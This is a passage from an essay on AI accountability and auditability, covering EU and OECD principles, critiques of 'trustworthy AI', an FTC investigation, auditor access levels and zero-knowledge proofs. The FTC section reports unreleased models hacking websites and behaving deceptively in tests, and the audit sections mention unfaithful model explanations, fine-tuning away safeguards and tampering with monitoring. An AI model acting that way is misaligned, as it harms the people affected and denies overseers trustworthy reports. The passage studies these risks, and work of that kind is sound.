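The group left out privacy and the impact of experiments on people because others had covered them well, but encouraged developers to include both in their overall assessment of accountability.

They wanted developers to answer for all five in a "social impact statement". Developers would review the statement at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. The suggested steps include checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing the error rate, and deciding who has the power to order changes to the system at each stage. The first round of questions comes before anyone has built anything, which addresses the worry about the box that staff fill in last.

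The statement is a useful tool, but the definition behind it is very broad. If accountability includes fairness, then the office that a court fines for biased software is not fully accountable, even though it has explained itself and borne the consequences. A critic who calls a system "unaccountable" might mean that it is inaccurate, it discriminates, or nobody will answer questions about it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

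The list also includes material specific to accountability, under the names responsibility and auditability. These two principles concern what outsiders can do about an algorithm, while fairness and accuracy mostly concern what the algorithm does. Members of the group explained in an article, extracted in The Living Library, that by responsibility they meant avenues for redress, public dialogue and internal authority for change, not legal responsibility. An organisation could satisfy the principles of accuracy and fairness and still offer none of these. Accountability has a more important place in the FAT/ML principles than in any other text discussed here, but someone who wanted a separate requirement could build most of it from responsibility and auditability, two of the five principles.

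### Six principles and seven in the AI Act

In June 2023, the European Parliament amended the Commission's proposal for the AI Act to include all of the expert group's requirements except accountability. Members adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full amendments, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, include a new Article 4a that would have required all operators to make their best efforts to follow six general principles. These were the expert group's other six requirements under almost the same names, and a new recital listed them too. Another recital said that the opacity of AI systems affects "accountability and explainability", so members had not forgotten the word.

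On the cross-cutting reading, Parliament saw no need for a seventh principle because accountability was how the law would make organisations meet the other six. Article 4a supports this reading. Under it, providers and deployers of high-risk systems would comply with the principles through Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management, documentation and record-keeping, and through their other obligations under the Act. Members also put traceability under transparency. Together, these provisions covered most of what the expert group had called auditability.

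The other reading starts from rights that Parliament added in the same vote. People could complain to a national supervisory authority if they believed that an AI system relating to them infringed the regulation, and could receive explanations of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Such a complaint involves an actor, a forum and possible consequences, so it is a form of accountability even though it was not labelled as one. None of the six principles provided for it. They described how organisations should develop and use AI systems, asked only for best efforts and, under Article 4a, created no new obligations. On this reading, Parliament left accountability off its list of principles but still had to provide for it separately.

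The reading based on the complaint right explains more of the text, because the right would have been redundant if following the six principles already made an organisation answerable. But this reading supports giving accountability distinct content, not a separate heading. It also fits the view that accountability belongs in enforceable law rather than among principles.

The final Act has no Article 4a. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers back to the 2019 guidelines and names all seven principles, with accountability last. It explains each of the other six in a sentence or so, but does not explain accountability before moving on to codes of conduct and voluntary standards.

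One can read this gap both ways too. The lawmakers may have thought accountability needed no explanation because the rest of the Act provides it. Or they may have accepted it as a separate principle but been unable to define it, like the others, as a way in which organisations "develop and use" AI systems. A third possibility is that the drafters reused the definitions they had and took the seventh name from the guidelines, since the six definitions in the recital repeat those in Parliament's Article 4a almost word for word. In that case, the gap would be poor evidence for any theory of accountability.

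The wording of recital 27 could still matter in practice. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to this year's amendments, points out that authorities and courts read a law's articles in the light of its recitals. Recital 27 defines transparency, but it only names accountability and refers to voluntary guidelines.

### How accountability reached 32%

In May 2024 the OECD revised its AI principles and moved the text on traceability and risk management from robustness to accountability, which it called "the most appropriate principle for these concepts". Under the expanded Principle 1.5, AI actors should ensure that people can trace datasets, processes and decisions to analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. They should also manage risks throughout the system's life cycle, in cooperation with suppliers and users where appropriate. Those risks include harmful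 bias and threats to safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property rights, so the revised principle again overlaps with most of the others.

The move changed how one database classifies AI rules. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) described how their project, Digital Policy Alert, matches 74 regulatory requirements from around the world to the OECD's principles. To follow the revision, they reassigned requirements on risk assessment, disclosure, management, monitoring and notification to accountability. Accountability's share of all requirements rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, while the share for robustness fell by 7 points. The shift was larger in Canada, where accountability gained 16 points and robustness lost 19, and in the United States, where accountability also gained 16.

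Accountability's share rose because the OECD moved two paragraphs and the researchers sorted the same rules again. No legislature had to change a law, though someone who read only the new totals might conclude that governments had begun to care more about accountability. Giardini and Fritz match incident notification to robustness, but the EU's expert group put the reporting of negative impacts under accountability, so a database built on its guidelines would presumably give accountability a larger share still.

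The 32% total includes rules on disclosure and notification, which give outsiders information, but it also includes rules on managing risks internally, so it doesn't measure how often organisations have to answer to anyone either.

The way official texts classify traceability gives some support to the view that accountability cuts across the other requirements. They have placed it under robustness (the OECD in 2019), transparency (Parliament in 2023) and accountability (the OECD in 2024). All three placements make sense, because the same log can help an engineer find a fault, a claimant understand a refusal and a tribunal question the office that issued it. But moving traceability to a new heading did not change who keeps the log or who has the power to demand it.

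## The case for leaving accountability to law and institutions, and where the three views part

The power to demand a log usually comes from a law or a contract. Some critics therefore think that accountability doesn't belong on a list of requirements for AI. One of their main arguments is that a checklist developers fill in themselves involves no forum and no consequences, so completing it is not accountability by Bovens's definition. The other is that software cannot be accountable, because only people and organisations can explain themselves and bear the consequences.

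Suppose the company that wrote the welfare office's software fills in ALTAI, the expert group's checklist, which asks whether independent third parties can audit the system. The company could answer no, tell nobody and sell the software anyway. It could also answer yes without ever having let an auditor in, and nobody would be responsible for checking. Stricter questions wouldn't help, because the company would still be assessing itself.

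That is a very good reason not to treat a completed checklist as accountability, but a weaker reason to take accountability off the list. A list can require a forum without being one, just as a building code can require fire inspections. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Wagner shares the critics' worry but sets six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. According to a DataEthics summary, *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, these include external independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

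The argument about software is easier to accept. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but a tribunal cannot fine it or order it to pay a claimant. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether only humans can bear moral responsibility, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer. The expert group addressed its requirement to organisations and never proposed that software should answer for itself, so the argument counts against the phrase "accountable AI" more than against the requirement.

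### Nissenbaum's four barriers

A better argument for law starts from why nobody answers for the harm software causes. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated these barriers for machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data.

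Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. Often no one at a company is responsible for every decision about a program, separate groups of engineers write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, choose the data, train and compare models, and monitor the result. Many of them start from a model that another company trained for general use. If that model proves biased in a particular job, its maker could be to blame for not stating its limits, or the buyer for ignoring them. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms a solvable technical challenge.

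The barrier of bugs is the habit of treating software errors as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a well-built statistical model gets some cases wrong. Experts usually distrust a model with 100% accuracy, since it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases. But people still decide whether a statistical model suits the task and how many errors are acceptable.

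Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part in the harm but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that developers can now use a mathematical guarantee to avoid blame. In their example, a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate both in tests and in use, so its engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected error. The welfare office could truthfully tell its 1,000 wrongly refused claimants that their refusals were also part of the expected error.

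Ownership without liability means companies claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, often in licence terms that users accept with a click. Cooper and colleagues report that some suppliers refuse independent audits of their systems because of trade secrets. Others blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

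These barriers support the case for law because they mostly come from how companies divide work, write contracts and own things, which a checklist doesn't change. Cooper and colleagues want lasting institutions that identify who is accountable and give others the power to call them to account. They also recommend strict liability for a range of harms. The party best placed to prevent a harm would then pay for it even if nobody could prove fault, and the victim would not need to work out which of the many people involved had made the mistake. But Cooper and colleagues distinguish compensating a victim from answering for a harm.

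Their article also contains a counterexample to the view that only law can help. Researchers came to expect developers to find and correct discrimination by algorithms, though the field could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues credit this expectation with weakening the barriers of bugs and scapegoating. This is some evidence that professional norms can change what counts as an excuse, but it doesn't show that companies' systems now discriminate less.

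### Objections to "trustworthy AI"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the expert group and criticised its guidelines as soon as they came out. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an opinion piece that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also worried that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

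Supporters of a separate requirement share the practical worry, so it doesn't favour law in particular. Metzinger's preference for law comes more from how the group wrote the guidelines. The journalists Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of defining uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, and identifying people by facial recognition, among other uses. Industry representatives, who made up about half the group, pressed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. The guidelines instead describe tensions between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

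So the accountability provisions on trade-offs partly replaced outright bans. Metzinger's complaint that no non-negotiable principles remained is slightly too strong. Smuha quotes a passage in the final guidelines that makes some rights, such as human dignity, absolute and rules out balancing them against anything else. But the guidelines leave it to the organisation to notice when a trade-off involves one of these rights. The AI Act now prohibits certain practices outright, which voluntary guidelines could not do.

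Smuha also points out that the group adopted the text by consensus and that every member signed it, although each could have written a dissenting opinion. Their signatures are weak evidence of agreement, since according to the first page, members did not necessarily agree with every statement. Some of the pressure came from outside industry. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if a section on long-term risks stayed in.

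Metzinger described "ethics washing" to university leaders as an attempt to delay or avoid regulation by cultivating ethical debates, Times Higher Education reported. He wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". Yet he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right. He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the strongest proposal in the Commission's 2020 white paper was to assess AI products before companies could sell them in Europe. His views therefore support adding law to the list more than they support abolishing it.

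AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, objected to the whole framework during the consultation on the December 2018 draft. In its response, Loi's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, it questioned whether the AI was supposed to be trustworthy or the people behind it, and what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical". The final guidelines partly addressed this by stating that trustworthiness covers all the people and processes around a system. Guidelines from outside the expert group are vague too. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, published findings that AI guidelines lump together trust in people, institutions and technology, and that no single principle appears in all of them.

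Loi and the co-signatories also observed that trusting someone often means relying on them without checking. If so, trust is an odd goal for a document that promotes audits, since people mostly hold others to account when they are not content to trust them. The signatories did allow for both, because most people can reasonably trust AI if a more competent and sceptical minority can check it. But they warned that accountability is pointless if society lacks people with the information, skills, motivation and time to check. Law has the same problem, since a tribunal whose members cannot follow an error report may have to accept the welfare office's explanation of it.

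### The Federal Trade Commission as a forum

A recent American case shows what general law can do without a list of AI requirements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a document demand more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

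On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

Most of what Bovens requires is present. The companies are the actors and the FTC is the forum. It can compel them to hand over documents, question their executives and go on to litigate. It has these powers under its existing authority to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not have to decide whether accountability was a separate requirement for AI. But in late October it was still gathering evidence and had not yet passed judgement.

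The case also shows some limits of relying on general law. The FTC acted after the incidents, and it has to connect them to consumer harm, which may be difficult if a model broke into the website of someone who had never been the company's customer. It also has wide discretion over whom to question, so it can use its power unevenly. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the attention to the company appeared to support this.

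The request for marketing materials suggests that voluntary statements may matter too, since whether a company has deceived people depends partly on what it told them. If a company publicly promises independent audits and never allows one, an agency like the FTC could use the promise as evidence against it. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

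### What lists do where law is absent or slow

Smuha replies to the critics that ethics and law are both necessary and neither is sufficient. As the group's coordinator, she had an interest in defending its work, but part of her reply is easy to verify. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make law. These experts, at least, saw the list as a step towards legislation. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines came out, they advised the EU to consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before use mandatory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

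Klöver and Fanta, however, report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. This is a small example of what Metzinger feared, though a few months' delay in one advisory group doesn't show that the guidelines held up the AI Act.

Lists can also spread quickly. Smuha counted 42 countries that had adopted the OECD's principles in 2019. Those principles overlapped heavily with the guidelines, partly because some experts had worked on both. The consultancy Technopolis Group describes countries in Latin America and elsewhere turning such principles into local guidelines and regulations. But adoption doesn't guarantee changed conduct, and Smuha cautioned that the principles were fairly abstract and that it remained to be seen whether countries would implement them.

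The best argument for keeping accountability on the list is probably that law takes a long time. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a welfare office's software until more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines. In the meantime, an office that buys software can use the list to write its contract. The contract could require the supplier to keep logs, give an independent auditor access and correct faults within a month, and a court could enforce those terms. An industry body could put the same duties into a technical standard or a code of conduct.

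This reply supports part of the critics' case, because the list has no effect until somebody with power adopts it. The contract would also protect the office rather than the claimant, who is not a party to it and might be unable to enforce it. An office that would rather not know about its errors can also leave out the audit clause.

### Where the three views part

The three views are partly compatible. Someone could think that accountability has distinct content, that it needs legal backing, and that giving it a heading on a list makes no difference. The views disagree on three points, and different evidence would settle each.

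Those who treat accountability as a separate requirement and those who treat it as cross-cutting disagree about whether audits, reports and redress demand anything that the other six requirements do not. A few clear cases of organisations that meet the other six but still turn auditors away, conceal incidents or leave people without a remedy would be enough to show that accountability adds a demand of its own. If every such failure also breached transparency, human oversight or another requirement, the cross-cutting view would be more convincing. Those who would leave accountability to law and institutions could accept either result.

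Researchers could test whether audits, reports and redress work without an outside body that has power by comparing what organisations do after a voluntary audit or complaint with what they do when a regulator or court can compel them. They could count how many faults the organisations fixed and how many wrong decisions they reversed. A simple comparison could mislead, because companies that volunteer for audits may have less to hide and regulators may pick the worst offenders. A better test would follow similar organisations before and after a regulator gains the power to punish them. If voluntary arrangements did about as well, the case for leaving accountability to law would be much weaker.

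The remaining disagreement is over whether a separate heading for accountability changes conduct. Its supporters expect it to make somebody clearly responsible for the duty, while those who prefer the cross-cutting view expect it to give staff one more form to fill in. One could test this by comparing similar organisations with and without the heading in their rules, or one organisation before and after adopting it. The test would have to measure something like successful appeals or faults corrected after an audit, rather than the number of rules filed under accountability. If conduct stayed the same, accountability could still have distinct content, but it wouldn't need its own heading.

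## Auditability: what makes an AI system open to examination

Before starting work on an AI system, an auditor needs criteria to judge it against, records of what it did, access to it, and freedom to report the result. In an audit of a welfare office's housing benefit software, for example, an auditor without criteria could describe the software but have no basis for failing it. Without records, the auditor could test today's software but not explain a refusal from last March. Without access, the auditor would have to take the office's word for everything. An auditor who had agreed not to report the findings might discover a faulty income rule and be unable to tell the claimants or the tribunal.

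Some of these things overlap with the other six requirements, so only what those six leave out can justify treating auditability as a separate demand.

### Criteria

An auditor can't determine whether software is fair until somebody chooses a measure and a threshold, such as a difference of no more than one percentage point between the rates at which men and women are wrongly refused. That choice can decide the result.

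*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 63 publications to find ways to score AI systems against the expert group's seven requirements. Fairness had the most developed measures. Researchers had studied the other six less, and the survey mostly offers starting points for these.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance (consolidated text, Osborne Clarke). This stops a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the score. But Article 9 doesn't give any numbers, so a company that expects 99% accuracy could set the pass mark at 98%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the company's. The paper covers frontier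 AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most advanced, and acknowledges that there are no agreed detailed criteria for auditing it yet.

Criteria can also apply to an organisation instead of a system. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. An auditor could use it to check whether the welfare office has made someone responsible for the software and regularly reviews its risks. The standard doesn't specify how to count a back payment or how many wrongful refusals are too many, so an office could hold a certificate and still use the faulty rule.

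### One refusal, followed back

Suppose a claimant appeals in August against a refusal dated 12 March. An examiner has to trace the refusal back through a chain of records to find out what happened.

The log entry should show when the software handled the claim, what data it received and what it returned. Here it might show a monthly income of €2,900, of which €1,700 was a one-off back payment. Without the entry, the examiner has only the refusal letter and cannot tell whether the software miscounted or a clerk typed in the wrong figure.

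The examiner also needs to know which version of the software produced the result. If the supplier issued an update in May, someone who re-enters the claim in August may get the right answer and wrongly conclude that there was never a fault. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the settings or the documents it retrieved.

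Configuration covers everything around the model that somebody can adjust, such as its instructions, filters, data sources and thresholds. Two offices could run the same version and get different results if one sends every borderline claim to a caseworker and the other lets the software refuse it. If nobody recorded the settings, the examiner can't tell whether the supplier's product or the office's choices caused a refusal, so it's unclear who should answer for it.

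Training data matter if the software learned to classify payments from old cases. Caseworkers may have mislabelled back payments as income for years, and the software may have copied the mistake. Without the data, the examiner can show that the software makes the mistake but not where it came from, and a new version trained on the same cases may repeat it. If engineers wrote the rule by hand, the equivalent record is a history of changes with the reason for each.

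Finally, the examiner needs the names of the people who approved the refusal and allowed the office to use the software, so that the tribunal can question them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that teams tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a rule for when to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

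*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss failures in how people and AI work together, such as unclear roles or poorly exercised oversight. Even if a log names the caseworker, it can show the same "approved" for one who reads every file and one who approves 300 refusals a day without looking. Recording how long each had the file open would help to tell them apart, but it would also mean monitoring staff quite closely.

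### What the AI Act requires organisations to keep

The AI Act will make parts of this chain compulsory for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. Article 18 sets a ten-year period for keeping documentation (Future of Life Institute, *Article 18*). Logs must be kept for at least six months, both by providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and by deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

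| Article | Who must act | What the duty covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Ready before the system goes on the market, then kept up to date |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical and quality-management documentation, any decisions by outside assessors, and the declaration of conformity | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market |
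| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least 6 months |

The difference between ten years and six months could matter a great deal to a claimant. If the office deleted its logs after six months, a tribunal hearing an appeal in November could learn how the supplier had designed the software but not how it had handled the claim in March. Six months arguably doesn't suit the purpose of a system whose decisions people can still challenge after that. But the office is the first to judge how long is enough, and data protection law may push it towards deleting the logs sooner.

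The duty also covers only logs that the organisation controls. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the office may have no logs to keep, and the claimant then depends on the supplier having kept them.

Article 12 mostly describes the purposes logs should serve, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, those logs must record the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The logging rules therefore do not require a record of who reviewed a refused benefit claim.

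Smaller companies may provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. This is probably reasonable for a firm with ten employees, but it could give an examiner less information. Older products may have no such records. Under the amendments on EUR-Lex, if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the duties apply, a company can keep selling it without meeting them as long as its design stays the same.

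### The office must explain, but the supplier has the evidence

Piernot distinguishes between which organisation had the legal duty in a disputed decision and whether anyone can reconstruct how the decision came about. EU law is becoming clearer about who has the duty, but the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so.

The welfare office has the claim file, its own settings and the caseworker's notes. The software company has the version history and test results. If it built the product on another firm's model, that firm may have the training data. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. These instructions should help the office use the software sensibly, but they may not be enough to work out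 why one claim failed. The Act requires the provider to keep the full technical documentation available to authorities, but doesn't require the same for deployers.

The head of the office might truthfully tell the tribunal that nobody in the office knows why the software refused the claim. The tribunal might reverse the refusal for that reason alone, without anyone learning that the income rule was at fault.

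The office's contract with its supplier could close much of the gap if it also required the supplier to announce every update and help with appeals. But a small office that buys from a very large supplier may not get those terms.

AI agents make the chain longer. An agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps, often using other programs. It might read the claim, look up a tax record, have a second model summarise the bank statements, calculate the income and draft the letter. Suppose the work takes ten steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. All ten will be right in about 90% of claims (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), so nearly one claim in ten will contain at least one mistake. Not every mistake changes the decision, but a log that contains only the claim and the letter won't show which step failed.

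To reconstruct the refusal, an examiner would need every request the agent made, every answer it received, the version of each tool and a list of the agent's permissions. Some of this may be gone by August if the tax office has since corrected its record. Different firms may also run the different tools.

Auditing each part separately wouldn't solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm when an agent chains many tool calls. In the benefit case, the tax lookup could return the correct yearly total and the calculator could correctly divide it by twelve, but the monthly figure would still be wrong for a claimant who lost a job in February.

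### Querying, looking inside and reading the files

Records help an auditor reconstruct past decisions, but testing the system also requires access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes between access to a system's answers, to its inner workings and to information about how people built and used it.

With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and look at the outputs. At the welfare office, the auditor could invent a hundred pairs of claims, identical except that one claim in each pair includes a one-off back payment. If the software refused the claims with the payment and accepted the others, the auditor would have found the fault without reading any code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. This access provides evidence about the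 actual system, works however the system is built, and lets the auditor ask new questions instead of relying on old records.

Casper and colleagues think this minimum falls well short of a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so an auditor who never thinks to test back payments may miss the fault. Queries don't let the auditor study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the flaw. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models made them.

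White-box access covers a model's inner workings: its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training; its activations, which are the values it computes for a particular input; and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result. It also lets the auditor train the model further, known as fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues argue that this permits three kinds of work that queries alone do not:

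- *Stronger attacks.* Gradients help an auditor calculate which change to an input is most likely to make the system fail, instead of guessing.
- *A search for hidden abilities.* Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can do the same to find out what a model could do if someone stole or modified it.
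- *Study of the model's reasoning.* An auditor may worry that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each want to hear. Queries can only turn up examples or fail to. If the model's internal values don't even distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is better evidence that it won't treat them differently.

The last method is not fully conclusive, since an auditor may fail to find a distinction that exists. Casper and colleagues themselves describe such methods as imperfect.

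Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, details of how an organisation uses the system, and the results of internal tests. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal reports also show what developers knew and how they responded, which querying the system would not reveal. If the software company had a test report from January that described the back-payment error, the tribunal could ask why nobody fixed it.

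The value of white-box access depends on the system. Casper and colleagues draw mostly on research into image and language models, whose inner workings are very hard to infer from their answers. If the income rule is forty lines of ordinary code, an auditor can read it. But their request that auditors disclose what access they had makes sense for both kinds of system, because a finding of no bias is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after a year with the files.

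Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors analyze the model on the company's servers without being able to copy it, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

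### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on differences in access. The levels indicate how much an auditor had to rely on the company's own statements.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
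| AAL-2 | Several months | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and all relevant staff and records | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade checks |

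They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-year, while AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain.

The higher levels cover a whole company because an auditor can be right about one product and still give a misleading picture of its maker. The company may use a more powerful model internally with fewer safeguards, or relax a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to become invalid when those conditions change materially. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, but software would have to monitor settings continuously.

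Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which would presumably gain from a bigger market for audits. The levels are still useful to a sceptic, because a certificate marked only "audited" doesn't show whether the auditor checked the company's statements or just accepted them. Welfare offices don't need hardware inspections, and few could afford these prices, but they could still state whether their auditor read the source code, interviewed caseworkers and chose which refusals to examine.

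### An auditor free to report

An auditor with complete access may still have no way to inform a forum. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies and outside evaluators usually negotiate individual, confidential contracts, and that some companies don't disclose who evaluated them. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

The proposed independence rules mostly come from financial auditing. The auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the findings, the lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the company, and people who move between the auditor and the company should wait before working on an audit. Auditing firms should also avoid relying too much on one client. Other fields typically limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are few developers to audit. A firm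 with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

A fixed fee doesn't entirely solve the problem, since an auditor may go easy on a company in the hope of another contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to find alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections would go on record. The public might receive a shortened report while the board, and sometimes a regulator, got the full one. If a company refused access without an adequate reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference").

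ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements, including competence and impartiality, for the bodies that audit and certify organisations' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't give auditors a right to enter a company that hasn't asked for a certificate, or give claimants a right to read the findings.

### Proving something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs could help when a company refuses access to protect its trade secrets. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework for using them to audit AI.

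The mathematical statement has the form *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. In the benefit case, *x* is the claimant's data, *y* is the refusal and *w* is the secret model. *C* is the computation, rewritten as a long series of additions and multiplications. Neural networks also contain operations that don't reduce to these, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For those, the company shows that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared in advance.

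Before any dispute, the company publishes a commitment, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint that binds it to one model without revealing that model. When the claimant appeals, the company generates a proof that the committed model produced the refusal from the claimant's data. The examiner can check the proof without seeing the model.

Ordinary tests can miss software that behaves differently when it is being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions scandal of 2015. Cryptographic proofs can tie a company's decisions to the model an auditor tested, so the company can't pass off another model's decision as the work of the one that passed. A system called ZKAudit lets a company prove certain facts about how it trained a model without revealing the training data, for example in a check for copyrighted material.

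But a proof covers only the statement somebody chose to prove. It could confirm that the approved software refused the claim without showing that the office entered the right income, that the rule was lawful or that anyone should have approved the software. The proof would be valid even though this claimant was wrongly refused. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this limit and treat proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the company complied with the law. A proof also can't replace the test report from January, because an examiner who doesn't know about the report wouldn't think to ask for a proof about it.

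Full proofs also take a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues think such proofs suit audits on demand, such as an examination of a few disputed decisions. For a constant stream of decisions, a company can generate proofs for a random sample, which takes much less computation but gives only a statistical guarantee.

### What transparency already covers

Most of the records needed for an audit already fall under another requirement. In the transparency section of ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether an organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision, and whether it logs its decisions. The audit criteria also come mostly from the other six requirements. The view that accountability is cross-cutting is therefore largely right about records and criteria.

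It is less convincing on access and independence. The group's transparency questions cover what an organisation can trace for itself and what it tells its users. The welfare office could keep perfect logs, explain every refusal to the claimant and still turn away every outside auditor. The robustness questions come closer, because they include whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate, which would normally involve an outside assessor. But an assessor checking whether hackers can break into the software has no reason to examine how it counts back payments.

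Auditability therefore adds something to the other six requirements, though less than its usual description suggests. It requires an organisation to let an independent outsider examine the system and report what they find. An organisation could meet the other six requirements without doing this.

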